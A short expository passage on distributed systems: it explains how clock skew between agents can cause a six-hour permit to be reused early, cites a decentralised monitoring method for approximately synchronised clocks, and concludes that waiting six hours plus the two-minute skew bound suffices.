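Permits also depend on the agents' clocks. If agent 1's clock is two minutes slow, it records its restart two minutes too early, and agent 2 may reuse the permit before six hours have passed. Koll, Momtaz and colleagues (2023) developed a decentralised monitoring method for a related problem, in which each agent measures its own continuously changing signal and the clocks agree only approximately. For the permits, if the clocks never differ by more than two minutes, it is enough for agents to wait six hours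 and two minutes before reusing one.
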